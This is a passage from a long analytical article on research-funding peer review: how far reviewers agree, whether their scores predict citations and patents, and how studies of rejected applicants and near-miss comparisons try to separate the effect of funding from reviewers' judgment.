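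*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* uses the intraclass correlation in yet another way, comparing the six scores that reviewers gave to a single proposal to measure whether they agree on its strong and weak points. Its 605 experienced reviewers read short summaries of invented proposals, and their agreement was 0.61 for a proposal with no weaknesses and about 0.27 for proposals with a weak investigator, a weak approach or both. These figures don't measure whether reviewers would rank different proposals in the same order, which a funder needs to know.

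### Discussion, training and extra reviewers

NIH reviewers discuss the better applications before giving final scores. To test whether discussion makes the scores more reliable, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers into four mock panels and gave all four the same pool of 25 cancer applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels.

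*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before the meetings and 0.67 within panels afterwards, but −0.05 between panels. Each panel had settled on a different shared view, so a funder that measured agreement only within panels after the meetings would think its process more reliable than it was. Part of the cause was talk about scoring itself, such as one reviewer remarking that another's comments were harsher than their score.

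There is little evidence on whether training makes reviewers agree more. In a 2021 trial, Hesselberg and colleagues randomly assigned 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam to one of two kinds of feedback. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's scores with those of the whole committee, and the other received a single chart of the committee's scores. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general chart. The difference between the two drops was not significant. The reliability of a three-reviewer average rose from 0.33 to 0.43 over the same year, but the reviewers' added experience could explain that. A modest benefit is still possible, because the trial was small and every reviewer got some feedback.

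In an earlier trial, participants matched descriptions to points on the rating scale but, as Hesselberg and colleagues point out, never reviewed a proposal. Reliability was much higher on this task, at 0.89 among people who took a short online course and 0.61 among those who only read written information.

Adding reviewers makes the scores more reliable, but it is expensive. The Norwegian funders would need between eight and 14 reviews per application to reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.75. If the estimate by Forscher and colleagues is right, the NIH proposals they studied would need 36 each, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

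### How much disagreement is worth keeping

A funder that picks a statistician and a clinician to review the same proposal wants them to find different faults. If such differences explain most of the spread in scores, low reliability is a sign that the funder chose its reviewers well.

Hesselberg and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement, following *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise comes from some reviewers being harsher overall than others. Pattern noise comes from a reviewer's individual reaction to a particular proposal. Occasion noise is variation in the same reviewer's judgment from one day to another. Of the three, only pattern noise can reflect useful expertise, but it also includes personal prejudice and rivalry.

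In the simulated-review experiment, 83 of the reviewers scored the same summaries again two weeks later, which gives a rough idea of how much of their disagreement was occasion noise. Everyone had read the same text, so any spread in the scores was disagreement, and the intraclass correlation between the two rounds is the share of that disagreement that lasted. Averaged over the six scores, it was 0.52 for the flawless proposal and between 0.31 and 0.47 for the flawed ones, so about half to two-thirds of the disagreement was occasion noise. Expertise hardly changes in two weeks, so it can explain at most the rest, which also includes level noise. The estimate is crude because only 26 to 30 people rescored each flawed proposal, and the second round replaced the numbers on the scale with words.

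Direct comparisons give mixed evidence on whether experts disagree with each other more than non-experts do. The Norwegian experts disagreed more than panel members did, which fits the argument for wanted disagreement. But *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that expertise made almost no difference to whether two reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. Whether pairs had more or less expertise, they agreed on 81% to 82% of the weaker applications and only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

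Averaging enough reviews removes most occasion noise and level noise, but it also dilutes expertise that only one reviewer has. If two clinicians give a proposal 7 out of 7 and a statistician who has noticed a fatal flaw in the design gives it 1, the average is 5, the same as for a proposal that all three thought was decent. Ten more clinicians who also gave it 7 would raise the average above 6 and make it more reliable, but the statistician's review would count for even less. Averaging would also dilute the score of a lone reviewer who correctly spotted a breakthrough.

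A funder could record the spread of reviewers' scores along with the average. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested whether the spread was related to later citations, using 227 funded biomedical applications with a median of ten reviewers each. Applications that reviewers disagreed about received neither more nor fewer citations than the others. But the study covered only the 11% of 2,063 applications that were funded. An application with one enthusiastic reviewer and nine sceptical ones would seldom have been funded, so the test leaves out most such cases.

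Whatever the source of the disagreement, the square-root rule caps the validity of the Norwegian averages at 0.71 to 0.81, depending on the funder.

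## Whether review scores predict results among funded projects

The reliability of review scores limits how well they can predict results, and finding out how close real panels come to that limit requires comparing scores with results. Researchers have often made this comparison only among funded projects. The largest such comparison used NIH grants, and two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

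### The NIH dispute

Li and Agha published the first analysis in 2015. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints it with notes for students. They studied 137,215 R01 grants, the NIH's standard project grant, awarded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it against the others the same committee reviewed that year, with lower scores being better. The funded grants' scores averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2. For each grant, they counted the publications that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those publications up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its publications.

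A committee with no research taste could still predict results by scoring only CVs, if famous applicants tend to write highly cited papers. Li and Agha therefore asked how well the scores predicted results among applicants with similar records, which they call the "value-added" of peer review. The table shows how much lower a grant's results were when its score was one standard deviation (about ten points) worse, as they added more controls.

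| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Review committee, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

The publication record covers the applicant's papers from the previous five years, the citations those papers had at the time of review, and how many of them were among the most cited of their year. At least three-quarters of the link between review scores and citations remains after all the controls, so the reviewers probably learned something from the proposals that the CVs didn't show.

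The scores predicted exceptional papers better than ordinary ones. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, 16% fewer in the top 5%, and 14% fewer patents. The link was strongest among the best-scored grants. A grant near the very top of the ranking produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than one at the 10th percentile, a difference about equal to the average number of such papers per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. The scores did not help screen out weak work, since among applicants with similar records, better-scored grants produced slightly more papers in the less-cited half.

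Fang, Bowen and Casadevall replied in 2016 with *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. By then the NIH seldom funded applications beyond the 20th percentile, so they kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. They split these grants into a more-cited and a less-cited half, at about 128 citations, and calculated the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here the AUC is the probability that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half, counting ties as one-half. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the halves perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The NIH's scores had an AUC of 0.54.

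The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% never received a citation. Fang and colleagues calculate that if the NIH had been able to fund only half of all the grants studied, choosing by score would have given a more-cited grant a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% in a lottery. The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.54, which implies about 53%.

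Two earlier studies had found no correlation between scores and results, one of more than 400 renewed grants at the NIH's general medical sciences institute and the other of 1,492 grants at its heart, lung and blood institute. *The Scientist*, a magazine for biologists, reported Li and Agha's results in April 2015 in *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success* (Williams). Ten months later it published *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success* (Grens).

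### How both papers can be right

The two teams found almost the same correlation. Li and Agha's first figure, 18.6% fewer citations, is about 54 citations, since the average grant received 291. Dividing 54 by the standard deviation of citations, 574, gives a correlation of about 0.09. Fang and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.0078, which also gives a correlation of about 0.09.

The teams used it to answer different questions. Li and Agha compared averages over many thousands of grants, where a small correlation produces a clear difference. Fang and colleagues asked whether a score can tell a funder which individual grants will do well. In their data, each percentile point corresponded to 9.6 citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile would average about 96 more citations than one at the 15th, a large difference when the median grant has 128. But citations vary so much between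 grants with the same score that the scores hardly help predict which of two grants will do better.

Fang and colleagues suggested that Li and Agha's result depended on poorly scored grants that the NIH would no longer fund. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science funding, finds this implausible because Li and Agha's curves slope the same way without those grants. The matching correlations also support Nintil's view.

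Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, suggest a compromise: reviewers can recognise the top 2% of applications and the weak ones, but essentially cannot rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. The evidence that they cannot rank this middle group is weaker than it looks. Fang and colleagues found that only grants scoring 2 or better had significantly more citations than every group with a worse score. To pass the same test, grants scoring 3 would have needed significantly more citations than grants scoring 4, and the true difference is probably about 10 citations. With roughly 5,000 grants at each score and a standard deviation of about 600 citations, the difference between two neighbouring groups has a standard error of about 12, so the test could easily miss a steady decline from 3 to 20. The decline may well be shallower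 there than at the top, as Li and Agha's curves suggest, but nobody has shown that it stops.

The correlation of 0.09 also understates how well the scores would predict citations across all applications. If the grants that Fang and colleagues studied were the top 20% of a normally distributed pool, correcting for range restriction raises the correlation to about 0.18. Skew in the citation counts lowers the correlation too. If the logarithms of the counts are normally distributed, the median would be 132 (it is actually 116), and a correlation of 0.09 with the raw counts corresponds to about 0.14 with their logarithms, or 0.29 across the whole pool. By these rough estimates, the NIH's panels achieve between a fifth and a third of the gain that perfect foresight would bring, though part of that comes from knowing the applicants' records.

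Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs the reviews, think that studies of funded grants cannot test the scores. Besides range restriction, they object that the NIH does not choose at random which poorly scored applications to fund. In 2007 and 2008, its institutes funded about one in six of the applications between the 25th and 30th percentiles, and fewer than one in 32 between the 35th and 40th. If staff chose well, these grants are better than the typical application with the same score, which makes the scores look less predictive than they are. Li and Agha's data fit this account, since citations rose as scores got worse among the 1% of grants with scores worse than 50. The problem should matter less for Fang and colleagues' sample, because the NIH funded about 95% of applications in the top 10 percentiles and 57% of those between 15 and 20.

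Lindner and Nakamura also object that the funded project often differs from the one the reviewers scored. Before making an award, the institute discusses the reviewers' criticisms with the applicant, who may correct a weak design or drop a flawed experiment. These repairs improve the results of projects with worse scores, which makes the reviewers seem worse at predicting results than they are. But the institutes also cut budgets and shortened projects, with the largest cuts to those with worse scores, which makes the reviewers seem better at it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

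The 2009 US stimulus law created a natural experiment by giving the NIH money for applications it would otherwise have declined. According to Nintil, Park and colleagues found that the NIH's regular grants produced 17.9% more publications per dollar than the stimulus grants, and that the impact of those publications per dollar was 12.5% higher. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a smaller comparison at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 165 grants below the usual funding line and 458 above it. There was no detectable difference in citation impact per dollar, but 165 grants are too few to detect a difference of the size that Park and colleagues found.

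Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, tried to correct for selection. They had reviewers' individual scores for 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, which accepted about 17% of them. They used a two-stage method that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. The first stage estimates each proposal's chance of funding from its scores and other recorded features. The second relates scores to results among the funded proposals, with an added term for how unlikely each one was to be funded, because a proposal funded despite a low estimated chance probably had some merit that the records don't show.

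The method needs something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the results. Franzoni and colleagues used the reviewer's workload, which ranged from one to 189 applications a month. Workload may not meet this requirement, since a call that attracts many applications may also attract better ones.

After the correction, reviewers' scores overall predicted citations weakly and did not predict publications. Franzoni and colleagues then measured each reviewer's expertise by comparing the text of the proposal with the reviewer's own publications. Among reviewers in the top quarter for expertise, a score worse by one-fifth of the scale was associated with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores predicted neither. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over the decisions but were no better at predicting results.

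The experts were accurate when they disliked a proposal but made large errors when they liked one. They may overestimate the importance of their own field or promote it deliberately. The foundation didn't assign reviewers at random, so experts may have received proposals whose results were easier to predict. A registered experiment, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and tests this by assigning proposals to reviewers at random.

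### Which results count

Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, reviewed 48 studies that compared funders' decisions or scores with some outside measure of quality. Ten of the 14 studies without a comparison group of unfunded applicants (71%) found at least some predictive validity, as did 31 of the 34 studies with one (91%).

The higher figure isn't necessarily better evidence, because in many of those studies the funding itself may have improved the funded group's results. Counting studies also treats tiny effects the same as large ones, and Gallo and Glisson note that many of the effects were small. They conclude that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones but not necessarily good from great. About two-thirds of the studies measured results by publications or citations, and only 12 used more than one kind of measure.

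Citations are easy to count and exist for almost every field, but they may make reviewers' judgment look better than it is. Clancy points out that most measures of impact reflect what the scientific community thinks of a piece of work. A review panel is a small sample of that community, so its opinion is unsurprisingly mildly predictive. If a field overrates a fashionable method, its reviewers will score that method well and its researchers will cite it, which will make the scores look valid. Lindner and Nakamura add that papers with exaggerated or invalid results often receive more citations than sound ones.

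The clearest error that reviewers and citation counts might share is undervaluing novel work. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that the NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates than safer ones, and that the penalty was larger for newer research areas and novice investigators. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) found that highly novel papers collect fewer citations in their first few years but are more likely to end up among the most cited. A study that tracks citations for only a few years would therefore treat some of a panel's mistaken rejections as correct.

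Gallo and Glisson found that studies typically followed results for about five years or less. Studies with longer follow-up were about as likely to find no predictive validity (20%) as those with shorter follow-up (17%), but too few had longer follow-up to tell whether the length matters.

A few extreme results can also change whether scores appear to predict results. Nintil discusses a study of 227 funded biomedical applications, which were later used to test whether reviewers' disagreement predicts citations. Applications with better scores tended to get more citations, but the most-cited grant had a poor score, and the researchers excluded it from later analysis as an outlier. Excluding it makes the average trend easier to see but discards the grant that may have mattered most.

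Studies disagree partly because some divide citations by the size of the grant and others don't. Gallo and Glisson report that studies of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute found no correlation between review scores and citations per dollar, but a moderate correlation between scores and total citations. Larger grants tend to produce fewer papers per dollar, so dividing by the budget can hide a real difference in quality. A funder with a fixed budget might still prefer citations per dollar, but someone testing whether reviewers can recognise good projects would want to compare grants of similar size.

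Grant size is also the main way that funding itself could raise citations in a study limited to funded projects. Better-scored projects lost less of their requested budgets, and Li and Agha didn't control for budget, so part of the link they found may be the effect of money. The size of that effect is uncertain. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British awards, found that winning one had no detectable effect on publications or citations but greatly increased the winner's later research income. Researchers who measure success by later grants are therefore especially likely to mistake the effect of an award for the reviewers' foresight.

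Patents are closer to practical use than citations, but few projects produce one. Gallo and Glisson cite estimates that about 10% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent and about 30% produce work that a patent cites. Patents can take many years. It is also hard to know which grant to credit, since five new treatments drew on more than 100,000 papers and nearly 20,000 NIH grants. One study instead measured the commercial success of 69 technologies that a US defence programme had reviewed, using licences, investment, product launches and a senior manager's judgement of each technology one and a half to three years later. The reviewers' scores weakly predicted success.

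The simplest measure is whether a project published anything. Gallo and Glisson used it on the same 227 biomedical grants, which reviewers had scored from 1 (best) to 5. The third of grants that produced no publications had a median score of 1.9, against 1.7 for the rest, so the scores did little to predict which grants would publish nothing. Publishing nothing isn't always a failure, since a well-run experiment may show that an idea doesn't work and journals may not be interested in the result.

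Experts can also rate the finished work and consider things that counts miss, such as whether a negative result was useful. Gallo and Glisson found only two studies of this kind. In both, the original reviews helped predict the later ratings, though one result depended heavily on statistical assumptions. Experts who know which laboratory did the work may favour the same famous names as the first panel did. A funder could reduce this problem by hiding the names and the original scores, but doing so for every grant would probably cost too much.

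### Panels and the individuals who may overrule them

If a panel's average captures less than a third of the possible gain, an individual with better taste might capture more. Clancy gives several reasons to expect this. An editor or programme manager has more reputation at stake than an anonymous reviewer, may be unusually good at forecasting, and can choose projects that work well together, whereas reviewers usually score proposals one at a time.

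From 1990 to 2006, the NSF let its programme managers award Small Grants for Exploratory Research without outside review. They awarded about 5,000 grants worth $284 million, each for up to $200,000 over two years. Clancy describes an evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, who considered the programme a great success. About two-thirds of the recipients had used their results to apply for a larger NSF grant, and about 80% of those who had received a decision had won one. By Wagner and Alexander's criteria, about 10% of the projects were linked to transformative research.

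This is weak evidence of the managers' taste. The evaluation had no comparison group, it drew on the opinions of grant recipients and the managers themselves, and the follow-on grants came from the same agency. The managers also used the power sparingly. A 2001 study found that they had spent about 0.6% of the budget this way, when they could have spent up to 5%.

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, allows a better comparison because it collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them. By law, its programme directors have discretion in recommending projects (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers proposals submitted up to 2015. The average review score explained only about 13% of the variation in which of 1,216 proposals won funding,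 according to Clancy's summary of an earlier version. About half the funded projects would not have been funded if the directors had followed the scores. Among proposals with the same average score, directors preferred those that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, and those that reviewers called "creative".

The projects that directors had rescued did as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial interest. If the scores were informative, the rescued projects should have done worse, unless the directors had noticed something that the average score didn't reflect. But Goldstein and Kearney had only 165 funded projects. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a correlation of 0.1, about the size found among funded NIH grants, requires about 780 projects, so an advantage like the one better-scored projects have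 at the NIH could easily have gone undetected. ARPA-E's directors also manage the projects they choose, so some of the rescued projects may have succeeded because the directors managed them well rather than because they chose well.

The evidence on journal editors comes from a much larger sample, Card and DellaVigna's study of nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, as described by Clancy. Economists usually post drafts before publication, so even rejected papers can collect citations. Among papers with similar reviews, those that editors invited for revision later received many more citations than those they rejected.

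Publication in a famous journal could itself have caused the difference. To separate this effect from the editors' judgment, Card and DellaVigna relied on some editors being more lenient than others. A paper that reaches a lenient editor has a better chance of publication for reasons unrelated to its quality. They estimated that publication accounted for at most half of the difference, so the editors apparently saw something that the reviewers' recommendations missed. Funders, however, have to judge work before it is done, without a finished paper to read.

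Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied a prestigious NIH training award for postdoctoral researchers and found that reviewers' scores predicted good science and later independence better than staff discretion did. By contrast, the NIH staff who made exceptions for poorly scored R01 grants seem to have chosen well. One possible explanation is that discretion works best when staff use it rarely and for a specific reason.

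Some funders offer a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Reviewers would often have a chance to use one. Wang cites a Swiss funding call in which 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

Wang compared ways of choosing papers from the 10,625 that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, supposing it had accepted 10% more papers each year. The papers with the best average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw. Papers chosen for having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score, did no better than the random draw (1.1 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2 points). In a separate comparison of 698 pairs of papers matched on average score, having one reviewer who rated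 the paper above the acceptance line made almost no difference to citations.

These results count against using a lone high score as a signal, but they don't rule out golden tickets. Reviewers who can use only one may save it for a proposal they know something special about, and their scores wouldn't reflect this. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Wang also compared average citations, which could miss the rare breakthroughs that advocates of golden tickets hope for. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017, so its records could be used to study how well reviewers use them. The study of that programme published so far relies on interviews and surveys about how grant winners see risk.

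## What became of rejected applicants and their projects

Learning what a panel missed requires tracing the applications it rejected. Researchers have compared all the winners with all the losers, followed individual projects whether or not they were funded, and compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Each method recovers some of the missing outcomes but distorts them in a different way.

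### Comparing winners with losers

*A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2010) compared the publication records of funded and rejected applicants at two funders. It covered 370 psychology and 301 economics applications to the Dutch research council's social science division, and 668 applications for postdoctoral fellowships and 297 for young investigator awards at the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). Success rates ranged from 13% to 32%.

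For each applicant, Bornmann and colleagues collected papers from about three years before the application and three years after it. In each programme, they also formed a "best-rejected" group by taking the rejected applicants with the highest citation rates on their earlier papers, as many as there were winners. The table shows how many more or fewer citations the winners' papers received, after adjusting for each paper's age, length and number of authors.

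| Programme | Against all rejected, earlier papers | Against all rejected, later papers | Against best-rejected, earlier papers | Against best-rejected, later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | +25% | +32% | −6% | +7% |
| Economics | +28% | +2% | −37% | −29% |
| EMBO fellowships | +60% | +21% | −29% | −17% |
| EMBO young investigators | +32% | +34% | −49% | −15% |

The winners did better than the rejected applicants as a whole, although the differences in economics were not statistically significant. But the winners did worse than the best-rejected applicants in seven of the eight comparisons.

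The best of a rejected group will beat the average winner under almost any selector, so their success doesn't show that the committees funded the wrong people. Under the normal model, if a panel with a validity of 0.3 funds 20 of 100 proposals, those 20 will average 0.42 standard deviations above the pool. The best 20 of the 80 it declined will average about 1.1 above the pool, because the analyst picked them after seeing how they turned out. The panel would need a validity of about 0.65 for its funded proposals to match those 20.

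Choosing the best rejected applicants by their earlier papers probably doesn't avoid this problem. The committees could have seen those papers, but Bornmann and colleagues counted citations to the fellowship applicants' papers up to early 2006, and the applications date from 1998. Most of those citations probably came after the committee had decided.

The later papers are a fairer test because nobody chose the applicants based on them. An exceptional citation record is partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the next set of papers. The winners' deficit shrank or disappeared in all four programmes, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Among young investigators, the deficit fell from 49% to 15%.

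There may still be a real difference, in which case past citations contain information that the committees didn't use. A funder could test this by picking the most-cited applicants from the whole pool, using only citations available at the time, and comparing those the committee rejected with the committee's choices who weren't picked this way. This would still test the choice of people more than the choice of projects, because an applicant's later papers include work unrelated to the proposal. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the merit of the proposals.

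They also counted individual errors using the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. They classed an award as an error if the winner's h-index was no higher than the median for rejected applicants, and a rejection as an error if the applicant's h-index was at least the median for winners. When they used later papers, between 52% and 63% of the decisions in psychology, economics and the EMBO fellowships counted as errors.

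By this measure, the committees in those three programmes did about as well as a lottery, which would produce error rates of just over 50% because about half of any group falls at or below the median and ties add a few more. The young investigator committee did clearly better, with errors in 36% of awards and 26% of rejections. The measure is crude. The average h-index in the other three programmes was between 1 and 4, so a single extra paper could turn an error into a success.

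The Dutch data also had known faults. An earlier study of the same council had matched applicants to papers by surname and first initial, and had left out papers without a Dutch address. In *What is the Required Level of Data Cleaning?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2016) used applicants' CVs to redo the matching by hand for 905 of the applications. The result hardly changed, because the matching errors had fallen about equally on winners and losers. The 223 winners averaged 48 citations to papers from the three years before they applied, and the 223 best-rejected applicants averaged 49.

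In a smaller sample of early-career applicants, the best-rejected applicants had a higher average field-adjusted citation score than the winners, 2.3 against 1.5, but the winners had published more papers, 4.8 against 3. Van den Besselaar and Sandström had used field-adjusted citations to select the best-rejected applicants, so that group was bound to do well on that measure.

Comparing winners with everyone who lost avoids this bias, but the winners' later lead may then partly reflect the money.

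### Following the project instead of the applicant

*Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* (Decullier, Huot and Chapuis, 2014) follows up 481 of the 488 clinical research plans that hospitals submitted to a national programme in 2000. The programme funded 101 of them. Eight to ten years later, research assistants at the hospitals asked the lead investigators whether each project had started, finished and led to a publication.

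| | Funded by the programme | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Projects submitted | 101 | 380 |
| Investigators who replied | 87 | 279 |
| Project started | 77 | 108 |
| Project completed | 54 | 67 |
| At least one paper published | 47 | 66 |

Among projects whose investigators replied, 54% of the funded ones and 24% of the declined ones led to at least one paper. If that counts as a success, the programme had a hit rate of 54%, compared with 31% for all the projects together. The declined projects produced more successes in total, because there were more of them.

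Nearly all of the difference between funded and declined projects arose at the start. About 90% of the funded projects began, against 40% of the declined ones, and investigators most often blamed a lack of money when a project never began. Once a project was under way, the grant made little difference. Among completed projects, 73% of the funded and 75% of the declined led to a publication, with an average of 2.9 and 2.8 papers per published project, respectively.

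These similar rates don't show that the panel lacked judgment, because the declined projects that started were probably better than declined projects in general. A hospital that is denied a grant presumably goes ahead only with projects it thinks are good or cheap. The funded projects had not gone through this second selection.

Of the 366 declined projects with replies, 36 had funding from the same programme in another year and 37 had funding from another source. Among those with no declared funding, only 23% started. For a funder interested in uplift, the 40% is the relevant figure, because it describes what happens when this funder rejects a project and the applicants can still apply to others.

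Investigators were less likely to reply if the programme had declined their project (73% replied, compared with 86% for funded projects), and those whose project never began may have been the least likely. But non-response can't explain the difference in starting rates. Even if every declined project with a missing answer had started and every funded project with a missing answer had not, 57% of declined projects would have started, compared with 76% of funded projects.

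Decullier and colleagues relied on investigators to report their other sources of funding, so some projects listed as unfunded may have used leftover grants or hospital budgets. Publication is also an imperfect measure of success, since investigators had published 51 of 67 completed studies with statistically significant results but only two of the six with non-significant results. The median time to publication was more than six years, so a funder that checked after five years would have missed over half of the eventual papers.

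The same group had earlier tried the method on a smaller scale. Decullier and Chapuis (2006), in *Impact of funding on biomedical research*, followed 142 research plans that investigators submitted to a regional committee in Lyon in 1997. The committee funded 54 of them, and 114 investigators answered a questionnaire six years later.

Of the 48 Lyon projects without any declared funding, 30 (62%) started. This share was much higher than in the national programme, probably because the Lyon projects were cheaper. The median grant in Lyon was about €34,000, whereas the national programme spent €17 million on about 100 projects. A hospital can absorb the cost of a small study without realising it, and Decullier and Chapuis suggest that hospitals were doing so.

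Only 40% of the unfunded Lyon projects that started were complete six years later, compared with 62% of those with at least one source of funding. The publication rates are based on too few projects to mean much. The lowest, 37%, was for completed projects with both committee and outside money, and there were only eight of them.

Even if every applicant responds, a survey of declined projects can't show what the unstarted ones would have found with the grant. In the French survey, about 60% of declined projects never started. The survey would record a strong idea among them the same way as a weak one.

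### Near misses and narrow winners

To separate the effect of a grant from the panel's judgment, researchers use near-miss comparisons, which look only at applicants just above and just below the funding line. Suppose the line falls between the funder's 20th and 21st proposals, which have average scores of 5.62 and 5.60. The gap is so small that chance has more or less decided which applicant gets the money. Across many such pairs, any later difference between funded and rejected applicants should therefore measure the effect of the grant, much as in a lottery.

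Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, applied this design to junior scientists seeking R01 grants from the NIH. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing from the NIH system permanently. Yet the near-miss scientists who remained later published a larger share of highly cited papers than the narrow winners did. This could be because failure taught them something or made them work harder, or because rejection drove out the less determined scientists.

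That last possibility is survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the people who are left. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near-miss applicants, and the two groups are exactly alike. In each group, 90 people write papers that become highly cited 15% of the time, and ten write papers that never do. If everyone writes the same number of papers, 13.5% of the winners' papers become highly cited. If rejection drives out the ten weak near-miss applicants, the rate among those who remain is 15%, although none of them has improved.

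Wang, Jones and Wang tried to correct for this by removing the weakest narrow winners until the same share of both groups remained. The near-miss scientists still did better, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved their performance. In the example above, the correction would work perfectly, because dropping the ten weak winners also raises the winners' average to 15%.

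In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) explain when the correction fails. Their study for the Research on Research Institute covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Like the NIH study, it compares the work that people published between an early application and a later one, so the comparison leaves out anyone who did not apply again.

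Suppose 20 of the 100 narrow winners apply again, regardless of how well their work is going, but only the ten most-cited of the 100 near-miss applicants do. Removing the ten least-cited of those 20 winners leaves ten people in each group. The remaining winners, as the best ten of 20, would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the near-miss applicants, as the best ten of 100, would average about 1.7. The near-miss group would still look much better, even if the grant had no effect on anyone's work.

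The data fit this explanation. Few of the programmes had a strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues estimated where the line fell and took the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it, which gave them 1,699 applicants. Among those who applied again five years later, the unfunded had published better-cited work in the meantime. Among all 1,699, whether or not they applied again, there was no clear difference. The unfunded who applied again also tended to have better-cited papers from before the first decision, which rejection can't have caused. (This is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the citation counts for those early papers run up to the present.)

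The setback effect also disappeared at all the funders when Traag and colleagues used a gap of ten years instead of five. One referee, whose comments *eLife* published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, thinks the whole effect came from one funder, the Austrian Science Fund. Another suggests that early-career awards often require winners to start a new line of research, which could lower their citations for a few years. The NIH result may still be real, since the replication included no American funder, but survivorship now seems the more likely explanation.

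Comparing all the near-miss applicants doesn't completely remove survivorship bias. Traag and colleagues measured average citations per paper, so anyone who left research and stopped publishing would drop out of the average. Counting total output, with zeros for those who left, would include the harm rejection does by ending careers.

The replication found a clearer effect on later funding. Overall, 26% of applicants who won an early-career grant later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. The grant therefore seems to account for only two or three of the 11 percentage points, and the rest reflects differences between the applicants. Even this small effect is uncertain, with about a 9% probability that the true difference is zero or negative.

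Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect, in which early success attracts more success. Traag and colleagues found that it came mainly from who applied again. They estimate that 36% of previously funded applicants of average quality would apply again within five years, compared with 29% of the unfunded. Reviewers didn't give the previously funded applicants better scores. The true gap may be smaller, however, because rejected applicants who moved to another country or funder would look as if they had given up.

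Near-miss comparisons apply only to applicants near the funding cutoff, who made up about 4% of the early-career applicants in this study. The result is useful to a funder deciding whether to make a few more grants. It provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who may have other offers, or the weakest, who might waste the money.

Traag and colleagues tried to extend their results to all applicants with a statistical model that infers each applicant's underlying quality from review scores and citations. Under their main assumptions, they estimated that the grant increased later citations. The estimated effect turned negative when they assumed that citations track quality more closely, so the grant's effect on applicants away from the funding line remains uncertain.

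The method also does not directly measure research taste. It assumes that applicants just above and just below the line are equally good, so an excellent panel and a poor one could produce the same result. A funder can use it to estimate how much of the winners' overall lead came from the grant and attribute the rest to selection. This works only if the grant helps strong applicants about as much as it helps marginal ones.

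### Listing the successes that funders turned down

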